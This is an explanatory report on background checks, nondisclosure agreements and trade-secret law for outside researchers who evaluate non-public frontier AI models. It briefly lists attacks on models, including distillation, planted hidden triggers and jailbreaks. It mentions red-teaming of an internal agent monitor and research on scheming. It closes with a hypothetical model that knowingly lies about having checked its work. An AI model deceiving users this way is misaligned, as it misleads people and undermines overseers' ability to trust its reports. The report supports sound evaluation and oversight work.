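# Vetting, nondisclosure terms and legal deterrence for outside AI researchers

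## Who the outside researchers are and what they could leak

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Internally, they run models that the public cannot yet use (non-public models). They treat the design, training methods and release plans of these models as commercial secrets, but they share some of this with outside researchers, who are not their employees. These researchers include academics, contractors and the staff of third-party evaluators, which are separate organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims.

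Developers have several ways to keep such people from leaking what they learn. A background check is a private inquiry into a person's identity, history and conflicts of interest before access begins. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that limits how the signer may use or share information received in confidence. The researcher's university or employer may be held responsible for a breach. Trade-secret law backs up all of these measures. It protects information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect.

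*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often take the risk of letting outsiders in without any law requiring it. An evaluator with its own methods may catch a dangerous capability that the company's tests missed, or show that the company overrated one, and governments and customers have more reason to believe a safety claim that somebody else has checked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons and reports that criticism from outside reviewers changed how the company estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, a model that anyone may download. Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, though the code does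 not define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues think that an evaluator is unlikely to leak and that the benefits probably outweigh the risk, but they base this on safeguards in other industries, not on a count of leaks.

### Five kinds of outsider

An academic who studies a released model through its public interface has no secrets to leak. This access also limits the research, because safeguards on the commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may prevent a statistically sound result. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that exempt noncommercial research on generally available models from confidentiality, which makes sense because anybody could have run the same tests.

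Pre-release evaluators see more. Before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organisations early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Those working on cybersecurity and biosecurity also received versions with fewer safeguards. Some could read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pre-release evaluators rarely have long with a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

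Other evaluators at this stage read the developer's arguments and barely use the model. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) did this for Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* faulted, among other things, what Anthropic had inferred from a survey of model use. Reviewers doing this kind of work see more of the company's behaviour than of the model's.

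A contractor with employee-level access, meaning roughly the same access as the developer's own staff in a comparable role, may keep a job at another organisation while using the company's systems under a duty of confidentiality. This appeals to safety researchers because some experiments need model access that developers do not offer externally, and becoming an employee would create a conflict of interest. Short visits can serve a similar purpose. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

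Embedded evaluators are third-party evaluators whose staff work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems. Pre-release testers report how a model performed, but embedded staff could also watch training, question employees and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have worked at Anthropic on such terms since October 2026.

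Finally, government institutes test models on behalf of a state. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

### What they hold

METR works with several developers at once and has had to decide which of its own files would do the most damage if leaked. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories. The least sensitive is what it has already published, such as evaluation results and transcripts of test runs. The next category, generic model access, covers unpublished results about public models and the keys (in effect, passwords for software) that let METR's programs query those models.

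The third category, sensitive model access, covers results and outputs from non-public models and any chain of thought the developer hides from ordinary users. It also includes the keys to such models and to versions without the usual safeguards. The top category, highly sensitive information, covers model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR admits the scheme is simplified. For example, it counts a public model with its safeguards switched off as sensitive, even though anyone can use the ordinary version.

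METR counts keys as well as documents in this list. A leaked key lets a stranger keep querying the model until someone notices and cancels the key, while a leaked transcript reveals only its own contents. Commercial secrets and safety findings share the top category. An internal incident may embarrass the company, help a competitor and matter to the public at the same time.

Sometimes even the existence of the work is confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know which developer has supplied a non-public model. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even when both people in the conversation know what it is.

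METR's four categories do not include model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief would want them most because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Most outsiders never hold them. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict evaluators to black-box access, in which the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers but cannot inspect the weights or the calculations inside the model. When an evaluator needs to look deeper, the developer can run the analysis on its own computers and return only the result. Even researchers embedded at a developer do not necessarily get full access. The METR staff at Anthropic, for example, are not allowed to see the model's architecture.

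Even black-box access can reveal information about a model. Someone who collects enough of its answers can train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. If the interface also returns log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, a skilled user can infer details of the model's size and architecture.

### Five routes out, and what could block them

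Screening, deterrence and technical prevention protect against leaks in different ways. Screening keeps unsuitable people from getting access. Deterrence makes people who already have access fear the consequences of misusing it. Technical prevention makes misuse impossible or limits what it would yield. METR does some of each. It screens new hires with background and reference checks, and it lets only the researchers on a given evaluation see that model's outputs. A dishonest colleague on another project therefore has no outputs from that model to sell, even if the law doesn't deter him.

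Background checks and penalties are best suited to deliberate theft, in which a researcher copies documents or passes on a key for money, for a competitor or for a foreign government. Checking identity and financial ties might reveal the motive in advance, and the threat of a lawsuit or a prison sentence might deter someone who weighs it against the gain. An agent is harder to detect and deter if a foreign state has supplied a clean history and a way home.

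Researchers who disclose something to the press or the public usually do so because they believe people ought to know it. An NDA addresses this directly by specifying what the signer may not reveal and giving the developer grounds to act. Screening does little, because a willingness to warn the public doesn't show up in a criminal record and is close to the independence that makes an evaluator useful. What counts as a leak is also disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A penalty strong enough to deter the disclosure of trade secrets may therefore also deter a warning.

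Knowledge can reach a rival without any document changing hands. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge. For example, an evaluator who has seen a training method fail at one developer may find it hard to set that knowledge aside when advising another. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to competitors. The remedies under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

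Conflict-of-interest checks help here, as do contracts that restrict where the researcher may work next. The threat of punishment is less effective because the developer would struggle to prove the transfer and the researcher may not be aware of it. However, a bar on working at two developers would make studies across companies much harder if it covered whole organisations and not just individuals. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for example, its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study of catastrophic risk.

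Careless leaks happen in ordinary situations. METR warns its staff about thin walls and about sensitive names in calendar entries, which the displays outside meeting rooms show to anyone passing. It also warns them against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. Even a truthful denial can leak information, because a researcher who confirms that she does not have access to one model narrows down which ones she does have. Honest people make these mistakes, so a background check will not screen them out, and fear of a penalty cannot stop an act that the person does not notice. Contracts and liability can still help indirectly by giving the employer a reason to pay for training. METR puts new staff through mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

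Nobody has vetted the people who break into an evaluator's systems, and they have signed no agreement. In May 2026, attackers who may have been after frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Intruders can be prosecuted under criminal law if someone identifies them. The agreement between developer and evaluator affects intruders only by requiring the evaluator to meet security standards.

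### RUSI's seven risk categories

The most systematic list of these dangers comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out seven categories of security risk and the people they see as the main threat in each.

| Risk category | What happens | Main threat |
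|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | States, competitors |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the training process to build a similar model | States, criminals, competitors, insiders |
| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden trigger | States, criminals, competitors, insiders |
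| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An adversary gets round the safety controls without altering the model | States, criminals |
| Accidental exposure | An error or poor protection reveals sensitive material | None (unintentional) |
| Credential compromise | An adversary obtains an evaluator's passwords or keys | States, criminals |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it | States, criminals, compromised evaluators |

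They also list weaponisation, the use of a model's capabilities to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. The table includes some risks that are not leaks. Manipulation and jailbreaks concern what someone does to or with a model, and both can happen without the developer losing any secrets. The evaluator is seldom the culprit, and in most rows the danger is that someone else gains access through her.

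*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* bases its categories mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual specialists. The work involved 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project, and the paper states that its views do not necessarily represent the company's. Google has an interest in how much outsiders may see, but the conclusions do not favour excluding them. The first recommendation in RUSI's online summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

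The evidence behind the table is thinner than the table suggests. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical, that their severity ratings are only indicative and that their real-world examples do not necessarily involve third-party evaluation. The list therefore records what well-informed people worry about, not how often outsiders leak. It also leaves out open models and access by government regulators.

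Hurel and colleagues recommend controls that fit the division between screening, deterrence and technical prevention. They propose security screening of personnel to guard against model theft, and vetting of third parties to guard against weaponisation. For accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than needed, they recommend training, multifactor authentication, credentials that expire automatically and contract clauses that require each side to report a breach.

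## Background checks on employees and on outsiders

A private background check starts when the person signs a form allowing the employer, or a screening company working for it, to ask others about her. The checker then confirms her identity from official documents and matches it to the names and addresses she has used. The rest of the check depends on this step, because a search under the wrong identity could return someone else's clean record.

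The checker next searches court records for convictions and asks former employers and universities to confirm the jobs and degrees on her CV. Her references can describe things that no record shows, such as how she handled confidential work, but she has usually chosen them herself. If she will see a developer's secrets, a sensible employer also asks about conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a rival, advising one for a fee, or receiving research money from a foreign state. Little of this is on public record, so the employer relies on her to declare it and then compares her declaration with what it finds elsewhere.

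Someone then has to decide what the findings mean. A ten-year-old conviction for drunk driving has little bearing on whether a researcher will leak, but a consultancy she hid from the employer has a great deal. Before rejecting her, a careful employer shows her the finding and lets her respond, since checkers sometimes confuse people who share a name. An outside researcher may find it harder to appeal, because she has not applied for a job at the developer and may never hear why it refused her access.

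American employers also face legal limits on what they can look into and how they can use what they find. SIFMA, the trade body for US securities firms, published its *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* in 2024 to replace a 2018 edition. Its reasons for the update included "legal and practical barriers" to employee background checks and restrictions on the surveillance and profiling of staff. Financial firms were guarding valuable secrets long before frontier AI developers existed. If they still have trouble with screening, a small research nonprofit can expect to as well.

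A background check would not screen out people who might leak information through carelessness. *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a course from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), defines an insider event as harmful activity by an insider "whether intentional or unintentional", so careless leaks count too.

### What developers require of staff and contractors

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the clearest written demand for background checks. The European Commission released the code in July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In the security appendix, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter the weights of an unreleased model. The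 commitment also covers people who might reasonably obtain such access or who can reach the systems that control that access.

If the concern is theft of the model, it is sensible to give the same background check to every contractor and employee with access to the weights, and to no one else. That rule is much too narrow if the concern is leaks in general, because an embedded evaluator could know a developer's training methods and release dates without having access to the weights.

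Signatories also commit to training people to recognise and report insider threats, and to limiting how many people can access the weights outside specially protected interfaces. They commit to periodic "personnel integrity testing" to check whether the safeguards against insiders work, so scrutiny continues after someone is hired.

The code has a separate list of qualifications for outside evaluators. They need expertise in the risk they are testing, experience testing models, and information-security protocols, and they must have agreed to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The list does not include a personal background check. However, the developer's duty to give evaluators adequate access applies "without prejudice" to the clause on background checks, so signatories can't use that duty to justify skipping a check the clause requires. The wording leaves some doubt about whether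 an evaluator who is not on the developer's payroll counts as a contractor. Either way, an evaluator who only sends queries and reads the answers would probably not need a check.

Anthropic also sorts insiders by access but reaches a different conclusion. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures Anthropic adopted to protect model weights from most attackers. It defines a basic insider as someone with neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights, and a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic committed to robust controls against basic insiders, but declared sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state out of scope for that security level.

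The people best placed to steal the weights therefore fell outside the standard, no matter how well they had been vetted. However, Anthropic promised to strengthen these protections as it prepared for higher security levels. Under its definitions, most outside researchers, who never handle the weights, would be basic insiders. These criteria came from version 2.2 of the company's safety policy. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced them in February 2026 and includes a section on selecting external reviewers.

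Anthropic also required partners that run its models in their own computing environments to match its security controls, including its protections against insider threats. If Anthropic gave trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, it had to show that other controls offered equivalent assurance, and it named user vetting, monitoring and log retention as possible controls. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity and trustworthiness of cybersecurity researchers before they can use more permissive models. The programme does not extend to other kinds of evaluation, and Hurel and colleagues call developers' access decisions in general "ad hoc".

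### Who checks the outsider

A developer rarely hires the outside researchers it works with. Their employers have interviewed them, hold their references and can discipline them. The developer usually vets the employer, which vouches for its staff.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes this approach as "security readiness". The Forum is an industry body for frontier developers, and the document covers what various members do or have considered doing. Assessors must show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it, by following strict data rules, keeping to confidentiality agreements and controlling who can access what. A developer can examine these organisational measures without learning anything about the individual who will use the access.

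Anthropic also seems to have begun imposing security requirements on outside evaluators in 2026, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a post on the blog of Captain Compliance, a vendor.

The RUSI framework, by Hurel and colleagues, makes the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for screening personnel and vetting third parties. It also recommends a compulsory assessment of the evaluator's security before access begins. Its table of controls does not break screening down into particular checks or divide the work between the two organisations, and most of the disagreements would arise over these details. For example, a developer might reasonably want to see what a check found, while the evaluator might reasonably refuse to give an employee's private history to the company it is about to criticise.

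METR is the best-documented example of an evaluator that screens its own staff. It runs background and reference checks during hiring, which take up one sentence in its account of how it protects confidential information. Nearly all the rest covers what people do once they have the job. That is probably the right balance for an organisation whose main worry is that staff will accidentally reveal something in conversation.

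New employees have one-to-one confidentiality training, in which a trainer asks them sensitive questions as they might come up in real life and they practise responding. METR's policy provides standard answers, rules of thumb and guidance on awkward cases. These help because improvising an answer is risky even for someone who intends to reveal nothing.

The training has to deal with opinions as well as facts. METR lets staff say that a named company's safety framework lacks a component that METR recommends, because anyone can check the framework. It asks them to avoid saying that no developer has anything close to being able to do a certain task. An ordinary commentator would be guessing, but a METR employee may have tested several unreleased models, so a competitor could learn from the remark how far along everyone is.

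METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The levels cover model access, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Documents and chat channels have the level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document externally without first marking it for that purpose. Most services accept logins only from approved devices, and software monitors the logs for unusual access to data. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of the code it uses, which only the people on that evaluation can open.

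These measures contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is a widely used standard for auditing how an organisation protects its clients' data. In a Type I audit, auditors assess whether the controls are well designed as of a particular date. Anthropic holds the Type II version, for which auditors examine how the controls worked over a period. A developer that relies on METR's certificate therefore learns something about the design of METR's security but very little about any one researcher.

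Checking outside researchers through their employers is weak because the employer wants its staff to pass, and the developer may see only an assurance that they did. A university may have checked a professor's background once, decades ago, for a post that did not involve trade secrets. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them.

Direct vetting by the developer would fix some of this, but it would also let the developer veto the people who examine it. A company that disliked an evaluator's last report could use something in her file as a pretext to reject her. It therefore makes sense for the evaluator's employer to run the check, if it is competent to do so, and for the two organisations to agree beforehand on what the check will cover. An independent researcher could go to a screening company that reports only whether she met the agreed criteria.

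### Twenty-six flags for one leaker

Suppose that developers give access to 500 outside researchers, and that one of them will eventually leak something on purpose. Suppose also that a background check flags 80% of future leakers and 5% of everyone else. The 80% rate is probably too high, because a person who has not yet thought of leaking has left no evidence of it.

The check has an 80% chance of flagging the leaker. It also flags 5% of the other 499 people, or about 25. That makes about 26 flagged people, each with about a 3% chance of being the leaker (0.8 divided by 25.75). A developer that rejected everyone with a flag would turn away about 25 honest researchers for an 80% chance of stopping the leaker.

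This result is due more to the rarity of leakers than to the quality of the check. If the check wrongly flagged only 1% of honest people, it would flag about six researchers in total, and each would have a 14% chance of being the leaker. To raise that chance to 50%, the check would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest person in 600. If there were five leakers among the 500 and the error rates were the original ones, each flagged researcher would again have about a 14% chance of being a leaker. A check is therefore more useful where there is already some reason to expect leaks.

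Passing the check lowers the chance that a researcher is the leaker from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 2,400, but the leaker still has a one in five chance of passing.

The numbers look worse for a small team. If six embedded evaluators, as many as METR has placed at Anthropic, are no more likely to leak than the 500, there is about a 1% chance that the check catches a leaker among them and about a 26% chance that it flags at least one honest member of the team. If it did, someone at the developer would have to decide whether to go ahead without a person who had done nothing wrong.

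Replacing an outside researcher who is wrongly rejected may be difficult. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that people who combine skill at drawing out a model's capabilities with deep knowledge of a risk such as biological weapons remain scarce. A developer that wrongly rejects one of the few people who can test a model for a particular danger may release the model without that test, whereas a bank that wrongly rejects one job applicant in twenty can interview somebody else.

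### What the polygraph study found

The same problem arose on a much larger scale when US agencies used lie detectors to look for spies. A polygraph records several bodily processes while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from the changes whether she is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the scientific evidence for the method, especially for its use in screening employees.

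The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed that the test scored 0.90 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a higher score than the evidence supported. An examiner can set such a test to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Spies as a share of those who fail |
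|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

On the sensitive setting, investigators would have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed. On the strict setting, the test would clear over 99.5% of loyal employees but miss eight of the ten spies. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify federal agencies relying on it to screen employees.

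The research behind even this assumption was poor. The committee used 57 studies to measure the polygraph's accuracy, and all of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which the subject knew exactly what she was lying about. Four also asked generic questions like those used in screening. Only one field study was directly relevant to the accuracy of pre-employment screening, and it was flawed. People with strong incentives and enough resources might also learn to beat the test, which is a serious drawback when the purpose is to catch agents of a foreign state.

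These figures are for the polygraph and don't measure how well background checks work, but some of the committee's reasoning applies to both. It observed that pre-employment screening involves predicting one kind of behaviour from another, and asked whether past use of illegal drugs, or lying about it, predicts future spying. A checker who finds an old conviction in a researcher's file has to make a similar inference. The committee also counted background investigations among the alternatives to the polygraph for identifying security risks. Some of these looked promising, but nobody had yet shown that any of them outperformed the polygraph.

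The National Research Council warned that confidence in a test can also do harm. Managers who believe they have already caught the spies may relax other precautions, and skilled people may leave because they have been falsely accused or fear they will be. Governments investigate people far more deeply before granting a security clearance than any private employer does, and some of those who passed have still gone on to spy.

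### The case for checking anyway

Much of a background check consists of confirming that a person is who she claims to be, holds the degree she lists and has told the truth about her other work. The base-rate calculation covers only the check's use as a forecast of who will leak. If a check shows that she has hidden a consultancy with a competitor, the developer can ask her to give it up, or can assign someone else, without estimating the chance that she will leak.

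Checks also take only a fee and some administrative time, and the employer has usually collected most of the information already. Catching one impostor would justify the expense of a great many checks. This argument depends on how the developer uses the results, though, because the harm from 25 wrongful refusals would far outweigh the expense of the checks.

Following up on a failed check can reduce that harm. The committee on the polygraph recommended that agencies, if they used the test at all, treat a failure only as a reason to investigate in detail, never as grounds for action by itself. Doctors similarly follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one. The polygraph had no such second test, but a background check often does. The checker can ask the researcher to explain a gap in her CV, or call the company that supposedly paid her.

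Suppose this second look clears 90% of the honest people with flags and 10% of the leakers. About three of the original 26 people would remain under suspicion, and the chance that any one of them was the leaker would rise from 3% to about 22%. This assumes that the second look does not repeat the mistakes of the first, as it might if both relied on the same faulty record. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to think that using several methods in sequence would improve detection, but found no serious research into whether this worked in security screening.

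People may also behave differently because they expect a check. The committee thought polygraph screening probably had some value in deterring poor security risks from applying and in prompting admissions. It attributed this value to people's belief in the test, however accurate the test actually is. A background check could likewise deter an applicant with an invented employment history, even if the checker would not have caught the lie.

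Combining a background check with limited access gives the strongest protection, because the limits still restrict someone who wrongly passed the check. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that no one have permanent access to the most critical systems. Anyone who needs to use them would ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. A leaker whom the check missed would then have to deceive a colleague each time. Anthropic says that large technology companies already use this arrangement against insider risk and that AI developers without their resources can adopt it too.

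Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures for outside evaluators, drawn from industries that already admit auditors and inspectors. The evaluator gets a temporary account that expires automatically, and she can see only what her task requires. If she has to visit in person, staff escort her and she reads sensitive documents in a designated room. They also suggest personnel screening, though most of the other safeguards would still work if screening failed.

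Developers could check people more thoroughly the more access they get. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and the ability to query it as one of the least dangerous. They suggest that developers set tiers of access according to an evaluator's clearance or the scope of the work. An academic who sends questions to a non-public model might need little more than proof of identity and a declaration of interests. Someone who can retrain the model, or who spends months inside the company, should expect a more thorough check.

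Monitoring can also catch what a background check has missed, but it conflicts with evaluators' independence. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluation sessions and review query patterns for signs of theft. Under the Code of Practice, signatories may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that could read the questions might train its model to do well on them. The two sides therefore have to negotiate what the logs will contain. The logs might record the number of queries and the account that sent them but leave out the text.

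Limiting access reduces how much a leaker can take, even if the background check fails to catch her. If the 500 researchers in the earlier example worked on ten projects of equal size, and each could open only her own project's files, a leaker could take about a tenth of what she could have taken with access to all of them.

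## What nondisclosure agreements forbid

Even a researcher with limited access to a non-public model learns some secrets, and her NDA sets out what she may do with them. It usually defines the confidential information, lists exceptions and specifies how long the duty of confidentiality lasts.

Most evaluators' contracts are private, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from some of its own, which it described as illustrative. The excerpts seem to come from at least two agreements. A supplier agreement covers evaluators who perform services for OpenAI. A researcher agreement uses different legal terms and contains the only time limit in the published text. The excerpts don't form a single contract, since an evaluator may have signed only one of these agreements.

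### OpenAI's definition of confidential information

The supplier agreement covers any information about OpenAI's finances, products, customers, technology or research that the evaluator gets through the work. The published clauses don't require OpenAI to mark the information as confidential, so the agreement covers a casual remark about a new customer as well as a description of a training method.

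The supplier agreement lists the evaluator's own "work product" as confidential, which presumably means test results, code and draft reports. It also lists non-public models and their outputs, so she must keep an unreleased model's answers secret even if she wrote the questions herself.

An evaluator may not own her report. Under the publication clause in her contract with OpenAI, she either keeps the right to use her work for noncommercial research and teaching or gets that right back from OpenAI as a licence. OpenAI would need to grant a licence only if the contract had first given it the rights to the work.

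The terms of the supplier agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator who publishes a reassuring report can't tell her readers whether OpenAI could have blocked an alarming one. OpenAI loosened this restriction when it published the excerpts, since information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator is no longer confidential. Its newer arrangements loosen it further. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work inside OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Two months earlier, more than 100 researchers and others had called for this kind of openness in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

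Three exceptions in the supplier agreement are common in NDAs. The evaluator may freely use information that is already public, that she rightfully had before, or that she got from someone entitled to share it. The researcher agreement adds an exception for information that the evaluator's organisation developed independently, but only if the people who developed it had no access to OpenAI's secrets. METR hides each evaluation from staff who are not working on it, so if another METR team made the same discovery using a public model, METR would have some evidence that the team had not borrowed it.

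The evaluator has to prove that most of these exceptions apply. The supplier agreement requires her to demonstrate that she already had the information, and the researcher agreement requires her to be able to document whichever exception she relies on. A careful evaluator therefore writes down and dates her own ideas before she sees the developer's.

An evaluator can also break the supplier agreement without telling anyone anything. She may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI, so using it to improve a test for another developer would be a breach. She must also take all reasonably necessary steps to protect the information. A leak caused by poor precautions could therefore count as a breach.

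### Permission to publish, and the two-year limit

An evaluator may publish research under the supplier agreement only if the use is noncommercial, the publication discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written consent, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing beforehand. She needs this approval even if she has removed all confidential information.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. If OpenAI disliked a report's timing, it could delay approval until after a launch without obviously breaking the agreement. Reuters saw a similar contract between a developer and an evaluator, which can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

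OpenAI has approved some reports, and lists METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 among those published after review. So evaluators can publish substantial work under such terms, but the list leaves out any reports that OpenAI refused and any passages that evaluators cut. Apollo's later agreement limits OpenAI's discretion more clearly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

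Under the researcher agreement, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Much of the other information will be out of date after two years. For example, a release date usually stops being secret when the product launches. Information that a competitor would still want by then, such as an efficient training method, is the most likely to qualify as a trade secret.

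An evaluator may not know whether a test result is a trade secret. OpenAI might insist after two years that it still is, and she could find out for certain only by publishing it and letting a court decide. Most evaluators would presumably ask permission instead, which gives OpenAI more control than the two-year limit suggests.

The researcher agreement also allows disclosures that a law or court order requires. The evaluator must first try to limit what she reveals, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would cover her if a court ordered her to hand over documents, but not if she voluntarily called a regulator, although whistleblower statutes may protect her separately.

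### A contractor's agreement at Anthropic

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became a contractor at Anthropic to get employee-level access to its models. He was studying how a model might come to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). With Anthropic's agreement, he published the confidentiality section of his contract, which he understood to be a standard NDA.

The wording looks standard, since its list of confidential items includes biological materials and mask works (the layouts of computer chips), which have little to do with testing a chatbot. The list also includes Anthropic's inventions, algorithms, business plans, agreements with third parties, and the pay and expertise of its staff. The duty of confidentiality applies to what Greenblatt read, heard or saw, and to anything he created in connection with the work, whether or not during working hours.

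Unlike OpenAI's researcher agreement, which has a two-year limit, his contract has no fixed time limit. He must keep the information secret until it becomes publicly and widely known through no wrongful act. Until then, he needs written authorisation for each disclosure and may use the information only for Anthropic's benefit and only as far as the work requires.

This rule is awkward for an outside researcher. Greenblatt wanted the access partly to do safety research without the conflicts of interest employees face, but his contract lets him use what he learns only to benefit the company. The rule did not stop the project, which he and his collaborators later published. He said he would ideally have preferred a more specific contract between Anthropic and himself or Redwood, but did not think this was important.

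The contract also protects other companies' secrets. Greenblatt promised not to use or disclose his former clients' confidential information at Anthropic, or bring it onto its premises. An evaluator who has worked for several developers needs a promise like this as much as the developers do, because it gives her a contractual reason to refuse if someone at one company asks about another.

Greenblatt said he had no non-disparagement, non-solicitation or non-interference obligations. A non-disparagement clause bars the signer from criticising the company, even if she reveals nothing secret. A non-solicitation clause usually stops her from recruiting its staff or customers, and a non-interference clause usually stops her from disrupting its business relationships. Without a non-disparagement obligation, Greenblatt could call a release reckless on the basis of public information, but he still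 could not publish a secret test result to prove it.

Some agreements have covered even the existence of an access programme. One researcher who tried GPT-4 before its release recalled that participants had to sign an NDA about the programme itself, and that OpenAI later released them from it. The researcher thought OpenAI wanted to hide the existence of GPT-4, but admitted having no proof of any of this beyond their own word. The account is consistent with *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), which found that developers expected strict confidentiality from pre-release testers because they feared leaks about what their models could do.

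Unlike ordinary confidentiality, an NDA covering the whole programme has the drawback that a participant who comments publicly on the company cannot tell her audience that she has a relationship with it.

### If an evaluator finds deception

Suppose an evaluator working under OpenAI's supplier agreement tests a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved partway through its development. In 40 of 1,000 runs, the model tells the user that it has checked its work when it has not. Its chain of thought shows that it knew the claim was false.

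Before OpenAI releases the model, the researcher can tell the company what she found but can't tell the public. The transcripts are outputs of a non-public model, and the figure of 4% is her work product, so both are confidential. The figure would be confidential even if she didn't name the model. She may discuss published research on deceptive models and ask OpenAI for written permission to say more. If OpenAI plans to launch anyway, the supplier agreement gives her no right to warn customers first.

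Under OpenAI's definition, a model is non-public if the company has not released it by the proposed date of publication. If OpenAI released the exact version the researcher tested, the transcripts would no longer be outputs of a non-public model. She would still need written approval to publish, because a separate part of the definition makes her work product confidential whether or not the model has been released.

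OpenAI may also have kept training the model after she tested it. The definition includes unreleased versions and snapshots, so the checkpoint she tested would still count as non-public even after a later version went on sale under the same name.

Her best option would be to run the test again on the public version. The researcher agreement exempts such results from confidentiality as long as they appear in noncommercial research. Her case would be weaker under the supplier agreement because she would be reusing prompts from her confidential work. A colleague who had never seen that work could avoid this problem by designing a new test.

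Suppose the new test finds the same false claim in only five of 1,000 runs. The evaluator could publish that figure, but without OpenAI's permission she could not add that the checkpoint had made the claim eight times as often. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed a serious problem or never had one. If the product hid the chain of thought, she would also have no public evidence that the false claim was deception rather than a mistake. The model's deception might even have become harder to detect, and she could not explain why she suspected it.

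If OpenAI never releases the model, the model stays non-public, and the evaluator can never share her finding under the published supplier clauses. Under the researcher agreement, she might be able to share it after two years. But the two years run from OpenAI's disclosure of the information, and she discovered the deception herself, so a lawyer could argue about when they began, or whether they began at all.

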